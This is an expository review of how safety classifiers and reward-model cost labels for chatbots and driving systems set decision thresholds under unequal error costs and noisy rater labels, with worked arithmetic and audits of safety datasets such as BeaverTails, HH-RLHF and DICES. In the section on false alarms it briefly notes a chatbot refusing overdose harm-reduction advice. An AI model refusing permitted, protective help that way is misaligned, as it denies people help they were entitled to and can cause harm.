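Raters may also break ties in a non-random way. Pan and colleagues describe two reasonable replies to the same message, one offering practical help and the other sympathy, and people choose between them according to what they value. If raters who have to name the safer of two harmless answers tend to pick the shorter or more hedged one, the cost model learns to assign higher costs to longer or more direct answers. The binary labels mark both answers safe, which pulls both costs below zero but doesn't close the gap between them. Letting raters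 record a tie would preserve their judgment that neither answer is more harmful than the other.

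## How unequal error costs set the decision threshold, in theory

A cost model gives each item a score, but a chatbot's filter has to show an answer or block it, and a driving policy has to make a turn or avoid it. The system treats an item as unsafe if its probability of being unsafe is at or above the decision threshold τ. If a missed hazard and a false alarm were equally bad, the best threshold would be one half. A missed hazard is usually worse, so the best threshold is usually lower.

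### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that an item is unsafe. The cost ratio r is the cost of one missed hazard divided by the cost of one false alarm, so if a false alarm costs 1, a missed hazard costs r. The two possible decisions have these expected costs:

treat the item as safe: p × r

treat the item as unsafe: (1 − p) × 1

Treating the item as unsafe is at least as cheap when pr ≥ 1 − p, which rearranges to

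p ≥ τ = 1/(1 + r)

A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 0.10, and a ratio of 99 gives 0.01. Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can be rational to act as if the less probable class were the true one. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. At a threshold of 0.01, 99 of every 100 items exactly at the threshold are safe. Blocking all 100 causes 99 false alarms and prevents one missed hazard, so at a ratio of 99, blocking them and allowing them are equally bad.

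The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In the general form, the cost of a mistake is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one on the same kind of item. Elkan warns that all costs need the same baseline. If a developer counts the harm from a hazard once as the cost of missing it and again as the benefit of catching it, a true ratio of 9 between the costs of a miss and a false alarm becomes 18, and the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.05.

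Safe RLHF sets its boundary at a cost-model output of zero, which corresponds to a probability of harm of one half. That threshold is right only if the error-cost ratio is 1. A ratio of 9 would move the boundary to an output of −2.2, and a ratio of 99 would move it to −4.6. The driving method of Chirra and colleagues also uses a threshold of one half. At a ratio of 9, it would penalise any state with an estimated safety of 0.9 or less.

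For an agent that acts over many steps, a threshold limits the risk of each step but not the total. If each of 100 steps carries an independent 0.9% risk, every step passes a 1% threshold, yet the chance of at least one hazard is about 60%.

### Probabilities that the formula can use

The formula works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 10% of the items scored 0.10 are unsafe. If 30% of those items are unsafe, a threshold of 0.10 passes items with risks of up to 30%, which would be right only for a cost ratio of 2.3. Good ranking isn't enough, because a model can rank items correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Elkan's example is naive Bayes classifiers, simple probability models that tend to rank items correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He recommends finding a suitable threshold for such a model by experiment.

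A change in the share of unsafe items also breaks calibration. Developers often add unsafe examples to training data because hazards are rare in ordinary use. Suppose 50% of items are unsafe in training but only 5% are unsafe after release. If nothing else differs, the true odds that an item is unsafe are one-nineteenth of the model's estimate. An item scored 0.50 has a true risk of 5%, and the right threshold on the model's scores rises from 0.10 to 0.68. Elkan proved a general formula for this adjustment.

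Uncertainty about p is not by itself a reason to lower the threshold. If a developer thinks an item's risk is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, the expected costs are the same as for a known risk of 8%, so at τ = 0.10 passing the item still has the lower expected cost. But the uncertainty matters if someone can examine the item more closely.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, set a threshold this way for donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted, and offering a hard-to-place kidney outside the normal order of the waiting list might save it. They treat leaving such a kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as needlessly bypassing the list, so the threshold is a one-third probability that a kidney is hard to place. Each of their two models recommends an action only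 if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. If neither model recommends an action, or the two conflict, the system passes the kidney to a human or a more complex model, which happened for 6.5% of kidneys.

Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples*, derive the same formula for factories that have to approve a production process, but they start with a measurement of how reliably the process meets its specifications rather than a probability. To keep the probability of a bad process below 1/(1 + r), the measurement has to exceed the requirement by 1.28 standard errors when r is 9 and by 2.33 when r is 99. Collecting more data reduces the standard error and therefore the required margin.

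### Weighting the errors in training

A developer can also apply the cost ratio during training, by multiplying the loss on every unsafe item by r. A flexible model then learns rp/(rp + 1 − p) instead of p. This equals one half when p is 1/(1 + r), so a cut-off of one half on the weighted model gives the same decisions as τ on an unweighted one. When r is 9, training on all the unsafe items but only one in nine of the safe ones has the same effect.

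Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and applying the threshold afterwards. He argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. A separate threshold also lets a developer change the cost ratio without retraining. Weighting the examples has an advantage when a model is too simple to match the probabilities everywhere, because it can improve the fit near the threshold.

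Weighting unsafe items more heavily and also lowering the threshold counts the costs twice. If a developer weights unsafe items by 9 and then applies a threshold of 0.10 to the weighted scores, the system blocks every item with a true risk above 1.2%, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 81 rather than 9.

### Capping missed hazards instead

Neyman–Pearson classification needs no cost ratio. The developer caps the miss rate, the share of unsafe items that the system treats as safe, and then minimises false alarms within that cap. The approach comes from hypothesis testing, and it can also cap false alarms and minimise misses. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)* describes both versions in medicine. A doctor caps missed cases when trying to spare low-risk patients a procedure, and caps false alarms when choosing high-risk patients for treatment.

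Finding a threshold that meets the cap takes some care. Li, Tong and Li (2020), in *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification*, simulated the obvious method, which is to adjust the costs until the miss rate on test data falls just below the cap. The true miss rate often exceeded it. They compare this with the "umbrella" algorithm that Tong and colleagues published in 2018. In the terms used here, it works as follows:

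1. Set aside some items known to be unsafe and train the model on the rest.
2. Score the items that were set aside and sort them by score.
3. Among those scores, choose the highest threshold for which the probability of breaking the cap is no more than a chosen level, δ.

Suppose the cap on the miss rate is 5% and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding it, is also 5%. With 59 unsafe items set aside, the threshold has to equal their lowest score. That threshold exceeds the cap only if none of the 59 comes from the lowest-scoring 5% of unsafe items. The probability of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 200 unsafe items, the same cap and δ at 10%, the threshold can miss five, an observed miss rate of 2.5%. A cap of 1% with δ at 5% requires at least 299 unsafe items. If 5% of items are unsafe, experts would have to check about 6,000 randomly chosen items to find 299.

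The guarantee is only probabilistic. According to *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026), no classifier that converges on the ideal one can guarantee staying within the cap with a finite sample.

A cap still implies a cost ratio. Li and colleagues show that the probability threshold needed to meet the cap is also the threshold for a particular pair of costs. If the cap leads to a threshold of 0.02, the developer makes the same decisions as one who treats a missed hazard as 49 times as costly as a false alarm. The ratio depends on the model and on how common hazards are. A weaker model has to flag more safe items to meet the same cap, so the developer may unknowingly accept far more false alarms per hazard caught.

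### How label noise moves the threshold

Under class-conditional noise, with a miss rate μ and a false-alarm rate ν, a model that fits the raters' labels learns η̃ = (1−μ−ν)η + ν instead of the true probability η. Substituting τ for η gives the threshold to use on the noisy probabilities:

τ̃ = (1−μ−ν)τ + ν

Natarajan and colleagues prove that this choice gives the same optimal classifier as τ does with clean labels. They also show how to use τ̃ in training, by weighting items marked unsafe by 1−τ̃ and items marked safe by τ̃.

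Suppose the cost ratio is 9, so that τ is 0.10, and raters mislabel 10% of safe items and 10% of unsafe ones. The noisy probabilities then run from 0.10 for a certainly safe item to 0.90 for a certainly unsafe one. None falls below 0.10, so a developer who keeps the threshold at 0.10 flags everything. The right threshold for the noisy probabilities is 0.18. In training, the right weight on an "unsafe" label is 4.6 times the weight on a "safe" one, instead of 9 times.

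If raters instead miss 30% of hazards but raise no false alarms, the uncorrected rule flags too few items. An item with a true risk of 0.143 has a noisy probability of 0.7 × 0.143, or 0.10, so the rule passes items with true risks between 0.10 and 0.143 that it should flag. The right threshold on the noisy probabilities is 0.07.

Low thresholds are especially sensitive to false alarms in the labels. The uncorrected rule flags everything whenever the false-alarm rate ν is at least τ, which is only 1% at a cost ratio of 99. Even noise that is equal in both directions can reverse a decision. Tripathi and Hemachandra (2019), in *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise*, give an example with a threshold of 0.25 and an item whose true risk is 0.20. If raters flip 30% of labels, the item's noisy probability is 0.38, so the uncorrected rule flags it.

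The correction needs accurate estimates of the flip rates. Suppose a developer with a cost ratio of 99 believes both rates are 10% and sets the noisy threshold at 0.108. If ν is really 8%, the system passes items with risks of up to 3.4%, more than three times the intended limit. If ν is 12%, the system flags everything.

Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, found that standard Neyman–Pearson classification methods trained on noisy labels still keep the miss rate below its cap but produce many false alarms. Some of the items that raters marked unsafe are in fact safe and have low scores, so catching 95% of the items marked unsafe requires a threshold low enough to include many of these. In one of their examples, the scores of each class follow a bell curve, the two curves lie two standard deviations apart, and 15% of the items marked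 unsafe are really safe. With a cap of 5%, the true miss rate is 0.6%, and the false-alarm rate is 70% instead of the 36% that clean labels would give.

Yao and colleagues' correction raises the threshold again. It requires deliberately low noise estimates, because even unbiased estimates sometimes overstate the noise and raise the threshold too far. With more than two classes, ignoring the noise can make the classifier either too cautious or not cautious enough, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

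All these results assume class-conditional noise. If raters never notice half-hidden motorcycles, those hazards will be missing from the items set aside to choose the threshold, and the cap won't cover them.

### Combining raters is also a choice of threshold

When several raters label the same item, a rule must set how many "unsafe" marks are needed to label it unsafe. Suppose three raters err independently, and each misses 30% of hazards and raises false alarms on 5% of safe items. Under majority vote, the panel misses a hazard when at least two raters miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. If one "unsafe" mark is enough, the panel misses a hazard only when all three raters do (2.7% of hazards), but it raises a false alarm when any of them does (14.3% of safe items).

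The table gives the cost per 1,000 items at a cost ratio of 9, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms | Cost if 10% are unsafe | Cost if 1% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if any rater says so | 2.7% | 14.3% | 153 | 144 |
| Unsafe if a majority says so | 21.6% | 0.7% | 201 | 27 |
| Unsafe only if all three say so | 65.7% | 0.01% | 591 | 59 |

If 10% of items are unsafe, requiring only one "unsafe" mark out of three gives the lowest error cost, because an item with one such mark has a 13% chance of being unsafe, which is above the formula's threshold of 0.10. If only 1% are unsafe, an item with the same marks has a 1.4% chance, which is below the threshold, and requiring a majority gives the lowest error cost. The two rules have equal error costs when 7.4% of items are unsafe.

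*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) shows that majority vote minimises the number of errors when the two classes are equally likely. Safety datasets rarely meet that condition, and minimising the number of errors is the wrong goal when errors have unequal costs. Majority vote is still common. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training chatbot safety filters, uses it to combine at least three labels per conversation, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) uses it to set gold labels from three annotators. *LionGuard* (2024), a moderation classifier, was trained on labels from three language models. Its developers compared majority and unanimous votes and chose unanimity because it was more accurate. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so their choice doesn't show which rule is better when missed hazards are worse than false alarms.

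A cautious voting rule can also lead a developer to count the error costs twice. Labels from the "any rater" rule have a false-alarm rate of 14.3%, so a model that fits them perfectly never gives a probability below 0.143. With a threshold of 0.10, the system would flag everything. The right threshold is 0.23 for these labels and 0.085 for majority labels. Keeping the separate votes lets the developer choose a voting rule after the cost ratio is set.

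Correlated errors weaken the case for acting on a single "unsafe" mark. Suppose all three raters miss the same 20% of hazards and each independently misses 12.5% of the rest, so each rater still misses 30% overall. The "any rater" rule then misses 20.2% of hazards instead of 2.7%, while a majority rule misses 23.4%. If 10% of items are unsafe and false alarms remain independent, the "any rater" rule costs 310 and the majority rule costs 217, so the majority rule now has the lower cost.

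*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that when errors are almost perfectly correlated, every voting rule performs like a single voter. It also finds that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if errors are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. In the motorcycle example, all three raters could have marked a clip safe because a van blocked their view.

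The arithmetic assumes that a lone "unsafe" mark is either right or wrong. If raters differ in their values, the voting rule also determines whose view of harm counts. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups in its data considered some items unsafe that the majority had marked safe, and a model trained on majority labels would not learn those concerns. Flagging an item whenever any rater objects would include them, but false alarms would increase with the size of the panel. Ten independent raters, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would together wrongly flag about 40% of safe items.

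### Where the cost ratio comes from

In some fields, people can estimate the costs. A factory can add up the expense of recalls and delayed launches. Li and colleagues cite studies in which experts set the costs for predicting recovery from head injury and diagnosing heart disease, but they also found that many studies chose costs arbitrarily or picked those that gave the best accuracy score. They consider it ethically impossible to put a cost on telling a cancer patient that she is healthy. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* raises a similar objection about anxiety and pain.

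These are good reasons to distrust a precise ratio, but developers still have to trade misses against false alarms. A developer who leaves the threshold at one half without choosing a ratio has in effect chosen a ratio of 1, which treats the two errors as equally bad. A cap on the miss rate is easier to explain to the public, but someone still has to justify setting it at 5% rather than 1%, and the resulting false alarm rate depends on the model.

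A developer can instead state a range of ratios. Ratios between 5 and 20 give thresholds between 0.17 and 0.05, so the disagreement affects only items whose risk falls between those values. Pollack and colleagues chose their ratio themselves, but they also plotted how many kidneys their models would reroute correctly and how many needlessly under other ratios, so readers who would weigh the errors differently can see the consequences.

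### One ratio or many

A system that uses a single ratio for all hazards treats every miss as equally bad. Suppose one answer has a 5% chance of containing a mild insult, and another has a 5% chance of containing working bomb instructions. At a ratio of 9, the threshold is 0.1, so the system shows both. If missing the insult is twice as bad as a false alarm and missing the bomb instructions is 999 times as bad, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.001, and the system shows only the first answer.

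Elkan allows costs to vary from case to case. In his example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is at least 4%.

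The bank knows the size of each payment, but a safety team would have to ask raters how severe each hazard is, and the raters could disagree about that too. Neither binary safety labels nor the score gaps learned from comparisons measure severity. Very high cost ratios also depend on small probabilities that are hard to verify. To check that items scored 0.001 are unsafe one time in a thousand, experts would have to label many thousands of them. A few broad categories, each with its own ratio or cap, would capture the largest differences in severity without requiring a severity estimate for every item.

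False alarms can do serious harm as well. Among kidneys with lower transplant risk, the most accurate model in the kidney study correctly identified 3,300 of the 4,944 that were hard to place. It also wrongly flagged 1,870 of the other 13,612, which would have needlessly bypassed patients higher on the list. Pollack and colleagues cite earlier work showing socioeconomic differences among people who receive kidneys out of sequence, so the harm from bypassing the list may fall unevenly.

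False alarms from safety systems can also cause harm. If a car brakes hard for a shadow, the car behind may hit it. A chatbot that refuses to tell a drug user how to lower the risk of an overdose could contribute to a death. If that refusal is twice as harmful as wrongly answering a similar but unsafe question, the cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm is 0.5, and the chatbot should refuse only when the probability that a question is unsafe is at least 0.67.

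## Audits of how often safety labels conflict

Corrected losses and noise-adjusted thresholds require estimates of the flip rates, μ for missed hazards and ν for false alarms. Most audits of safety datasets instead measure how often two people give the same item the same label, which can be done without knowing the correct label.

### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the raters rarely agree on which items are unsafe. Suppose two raters each mark 5 of 100 driving clips unsafe, but they have only one of those clips in common. They agree on that clip and on the 91 clips that neither marked unsafe, so their agreement is 92%. Yet each rater marked safe four of the five clips that the other marked unsafe.

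Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ expected from two raters who label at random but use each label as often as the real ones do:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, random raters would both say "unsafe" for 0.25% of clips and both say "safe" for 90.25%, so pₑ is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16. If each rater had marked half the clips unsafe, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

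Kappa also depends on how common hazards are. If half the items are unsafe, two raters who each independently miss 30% of hazards and wrongly flag 5% of safe items will agree on 74% of items, with a kappa of 0.45. If 5% are unsafe, the same raters will agree on 89%, with a kappa of 0.27. A difference in agreement or kappa between datasets may therefore reflect how common hazards are rather than how skilled the raters are.

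*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DiaSafety, an early safety dataset of about 11,000 short exchanges from Reddit and from chatbots of the time. Three crowdworkers labelled each exchange in three of the dataset's categories. Their agreement was low, with an overall kappa of 0.37. Kappa was 0.50 for replies that offend the user, 0.36 for biased opinions and 0.24 for replies that ignore a risk to the user's health.

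These crowdworkers had good records on earlier tasks, and the researchers rejected work that failed embedded test questions. But the labelling task was hard by design, because the researchers removed replies that were unsafe on their own and kept those whose safety depended on context, such as "I think so" in reply to a racist remark. They also left out opinions on sensitive topics because the definition was too subjective. Including them might have lowered the overall kappa further.

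### Agreement on safe, and on safer

Dai and colleagues tested whether raters agree more when they judge safety and helpfulness separately. Crowdworkers who gave one overall preference between answers from the first round of Safe RLHF agreed 61.65% of the time. With separate judgments, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The research team approved at least 90% of the separate labels it checked, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. These results fit Dai and colleagues' view that a single judgment confuses raters when helpfulness and safety conflict.

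Even after the improvement, the project's carefully selected raters disagreed on a third of safety judgments. Only 70 of about 200 candidates had passed the selection test, which required 90% agreement with the research team's answers.

The larger release of BeaverTails has about 3.3 labels per question-answer pair, so Ji and colleagues could measure agreement there too. The kappas in the table are approximate. They are calculated from the published percentages, assuming that those percentages compare raters two at a time and that raters choose each of the two answers in a comparison equally often.

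| Dataset and judgment | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, one overall preference | 61.65% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF, safety | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| BeaverTails, safe or unsafe | 81.68% | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, which answer is less harmful | 60.91% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails, which answer is more helpful | 62.39% | 0.25 |

The Safe RLHF safety figure probably describes comparisons, since it comes from an experiment on preference labelling. If so, both projects found only modest agreement on which answer is safer, while BeaverTails raters agreed much more often on whether an answer is safe. Raters probably agree less on comparisons because two answers to the same provocative question are often about equally harmful. BeaverTails also requires safe answers to rank above unsafe ones, which settles some comparisons in advance, so agreement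 on the rest may be lower than 60.91%.

If raters disagreed only because of independent mistakes, and both labels were equally likely to be wrong, 81.68% agreement would mean that about 10% of the binary labels were wrong, and 60.91% agreement would mean that about 27% of the comparisons were wrong. These are rough estimates, not measured error rates, because raters also disagree over values and unclear rules, and they can make the same mistake.

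Comparisons can be at least as reliable as single ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 participants in a graduate course 720 pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic released. Two people judged each pair. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at a separate time, chose the better answer or said that neither was better. Their direct choices matched 59% of the time (kappa 0.40), while the preferences implied by their ratings matched 54% of the time (kappa 0.38).

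The same person's two judgments of a pair also matched only 60% of the time. Pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format usually did not in the other, so the format, rather than the answers, caused much of the difficulty. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about "quality" and deliberately left it undefined, so the percentages may not apply to safety. But their result weakens the common assumption that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them.

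### What a cost model's accuracy measures

The Safe RLHF cost models show a similar gap between safety labels and rankings. Over the three training rounds, they matched the crowdworkers' safe or unsafe labels on 95.6%, 84.5% and 85.9% of test answers, and their rankings on 74.5%, 76.1% and 74.2% of pairs. A separate model, trained on a balanced mix from all three rounds, matched 85.8% of the labels and 70.4% of the rankings. Label accuracy fell after the first round, when researchers added prompts they had written to provoke unsafe answers. These prompts may have produced more borderline cases.

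A model can match raters about 75% of the time even when raters match each other only 66.53% of the time. If each rater independently departs from the consensus order on 21% of pairs, two raters agree on about 67% of pairs, while a model that always gives the consensus order agrees with a single rater on 79%. A ranking accuracy of 75% could therefore be close to the best that these labels allow.

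The same accuracy figure could also hide serious faults. It measures agreement with recorded labels, so a hazard that both the raters and the model miss counts as correct, while a hazard that the model correctly flags but the raters missed counts as an error.

### Severity levels and AI assistance

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a successor to BeaverTails, labels 265,000 question-answer pairs in 19 harm categories and rates the harm in unsafe pairs as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is brief, and affected people can recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and it can seriously hurt individuals or have limited effects on groups. Severe harm is widespread and lasting and requires a national or international response.

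Developers need this kind of information to set different cost ratios for different hazards, but severity levels are harder to predict than the basic safe or unsafe label. A classifier trained on the dataset separated safe from unsafe pairs with 93% accuracy, but its predictions matched the label for only 64% of pairs labelled severe and 47% of those labelled minor. Inconsistent severity labels and limits of the classifier could each explain part of this.

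At least 28 people labelled the dataset jointly with AI, which the researchers say made the labels much more consistent. The AI may improve the labels by catching slips, but if people simply accept its suggestions, they will agree with each other even where it is wrong. The team also reduced garbled and unclear answers by 32% compared with BeaverTails, which should help raters because a meaningless reply gives them little to judge.

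### "Safer" does not mean "safe"

A rater can correctly pick the less harmful of two answers, but a developer may then wrongly assume that answer is safe. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audits Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF), the source of Dsouza and Kovatchev's pairs. For the harmlessness portion, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies and then pick the more harmful of two answers, without giving them a definition of harm.

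The auditors read about 4,200 conversations that ended in the answer chosen as less harmful. They judged 43.7% harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. In the remaining 11.8%, the chatbot had refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was dangerous.

The 43.7% figure does not measure rater error, because the rejected answer could have been worse. Chehbouni and colleagues describe an "illusion of choice", in which raters had no harmless answer to pick. A model trained to imitate the chosen answers could still learn to give harmful or useless replies.

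Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found the same problem on a larger scale. For direct preference optimisation, they wanted pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. They took 92,840 pairs, 43,452 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge every answer as safe or unsafe. It judged 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe. Only 10,931 of all the pairs (11.8%) had the safe chosen answer and unsafe rejected answer they wanted.

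Kumar and colleagues describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as "effectively inverted". Their own counts support a milder conclusion. The published percentages are enough to work out how often each combination of verdicts occurred:

| GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer safe, rejected answer unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
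| Chosen answer unsafe, rejected answer safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

A safety label is clearly inverted only if the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, which was the case in 0.3% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. In nearly all the other discarded pairs from that dataset, both answers were unsafe. Raters may have ranked many of those pairs wrongly, but a screen that only classifies each answer as safe or unsafe cannot detect this.

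The HH-RLHF figures have a different cause. Chehbouni and colleagues report that about 73% of the dataset is its helpfulness portion, where raters picked the more helpful answer. Two replies to a cooking question, for example, are normally both safe, and a rater's preference for one doesn't indicate whether the other is safe.

Most of the discarded pairs were therefore unsuitable for the researchers' purpose rather than mislabelled. They could still be used to train a cost model like the one in Safe RLHF, which also trains on a separate label for each answer.

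The screen makes mistakes too. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 answers from their own experiments, half of which it had called safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labelled the answers without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with it on 93% of the answers, but judged 13 of the 100 it had called safe to be unsafe, and only one of the 100 it had called unsafe to be safe. If the same proportion held for the training pairs, about one in eight of the chosen answers that survived the screen would be unsafe. The test used answers to other prompts, so the real proportion could be higher or lower.

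Three other language models, tested as judges, agreed with the researchers on 82% to 91% of the same answers, so each would probably have kept a somewhat different set of pairs.

Kumar and colleagues also built pairs from BeaverTails, each matching an answer that raters had marked safe with one they had marked unsafe for the same question. Models trained on these pairs favoured the safe answer in about 63% of test pairs, compared with about 89% for models trained and tested on the screened data. The researchers suggest that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. Part of the difference could also arise because the screen kept only pairs on which GPT-4o-mini and the human raters agreed, which are probably easier.

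### Raters who contradict themselves

Two people may disagree because their values differ, but that doesn't explain why one person would give conflicting answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer prompts accurately. They found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

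They argue that many of these conflicts arise because people often have no settled opinion on an unfamiliar question and form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. They report that the conflicts persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation of inattention. The 16.7% figure comes from only three equivalent pairs, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater might have seen a real difference between them.

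To measure inconsistency more broadly, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings, and they counted a high ratio as inconsistent. The half of raters with lower ratios rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half. If the ratio does measure unreliability, the less reliable raters were also more permissive, and averaging over everyone would understate harm.

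But a high ratio can also come from careful judgment. If one privacy question is about hiding an address and another is about finding a stranger's address, a rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a larger variance than one who scores both 80. Lower harm ratings may reflect a more permissive view rather than a less stable one.

The researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly sampled five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above the midpoint. Compared with using all raters, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they sampled only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they sampled only from the less consistent half. The reported figure may combine both counts, since 28 of 150 prompts is about 18.6%. If so, removing the inconsistent raters changed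 only 17 verdicts, or about 11%.

Either figure would matter for a dataset with few labels per item, but neither shows that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves the trained model. Filtering would reduce missed hazards if the removed raters were careless, but would add false alarms if they were making finer distinctions.

Developers can't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that a reliable score requires at least 15–20 repeated items per rater. This check can find raters who answer at random, but not those who misread the instructions the same way every time.

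### Agreement and the two kinds of error

Raters who all overlook the same hazard agree perfectly, so high agreement does not show that the labels are correct. Agreement figures also fail to separate missed hazards from false alarms. In BeaverTails, raters marked about 55% of answers unsafe and agreed on 81.68% of them. If they err independently, at least two very different error patterns fit both figures:

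- Raters miss 17% of hazards and raise no false alarms, and 66% of the answers are truly unsafe.
- Raters miss no hazards and wrongly flag 21% of safe answers, and 44% of the answers are truly unsafe.

Per 1,000 answers, each rater would miss about 110 hazards in one case and raise about 115 false alarms in the other. If a missed hazard counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the weighted error total would be about 990 in the first case and 115 in the second. Kappa is the same in both, because it depends only on how often raters agree and how often they use each label.

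Dawid and Skene's method could help tell such cases apart, but it requires a record of who gave each label. Many datasets lack one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the data available for analysis do not reliably include rater IDs. Without rater IDs, developers cannot estimate each rater's error rates or remove an unreliable rater's labels.

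## Rater panel studies of who disagrees about safety and why

Many safety datasets have only three to five labels per item, too few to tell one careless rater from a sizeable minority. Suppose 30% of people would call a chatbot's reply unsafe. Three random raters will all mark it safe about a third of the time, leaving no sign of disagreement in the dataset. If 40% would call it unsafe, a majority of five raters will still do so 32% of the time. With 100 raters, the share who call it unsafe is usually within ten percentage points of the true share, and there are enough people to compare older raters with younger ones, or one country with another.

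Several research groups have paid for panels of this size and found a lot of disagreement, but age, gender, ethnicity and country explain only a small part of it.

### The DICES panel

Several later studies reuse the labels that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues describe in *DICES Dataset* (2023). The conversations in DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies over at most five turns. In one part, DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations. In the other, DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India shared 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

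Raters for DICES-350 answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. A single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. This rule catches many kinds of harm, but it also means that one mistaken "yes" can make a safe reply count as unsafe. A rater with an independent 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would flag 28% of safe replies. In the final data, just over 60% of the overall ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

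The recruiters aimed for equal numbers in each of 12 groups, combining three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. They came fairly close on race and ethnicity but less so on age. After quality checks, 104 raters remained, of whom 49 belonged to Generation Z and only 27 to Generation X or older.

DICES-350 also has a gold label for every conversation, given by one of the company's trust and safety experts and verified by a pool of five experts. The crowd's majority vote differed from the gold label on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on 4% the reverse. The researchers tried to draw half the sample from unsafe conversations. If half the gold labels are unsafe, the crowd's majority missed 60% of the hazards that the experts saw and raised false alarms on 8% of the rest. With 104 raters per conversation, chance explains little of this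 gap, so more raters of the same kind would not close it.

Agreement within groups depends on how one measures it. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a measure that corrects for chance. When agreement was measured as the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters, of whom there were only 13, agreed least. The rankings may differ because a group that usually answers "safe" will have a large majority on most items even if its members seldom flag the same ones.

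### Careless raters and unusual opinions

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

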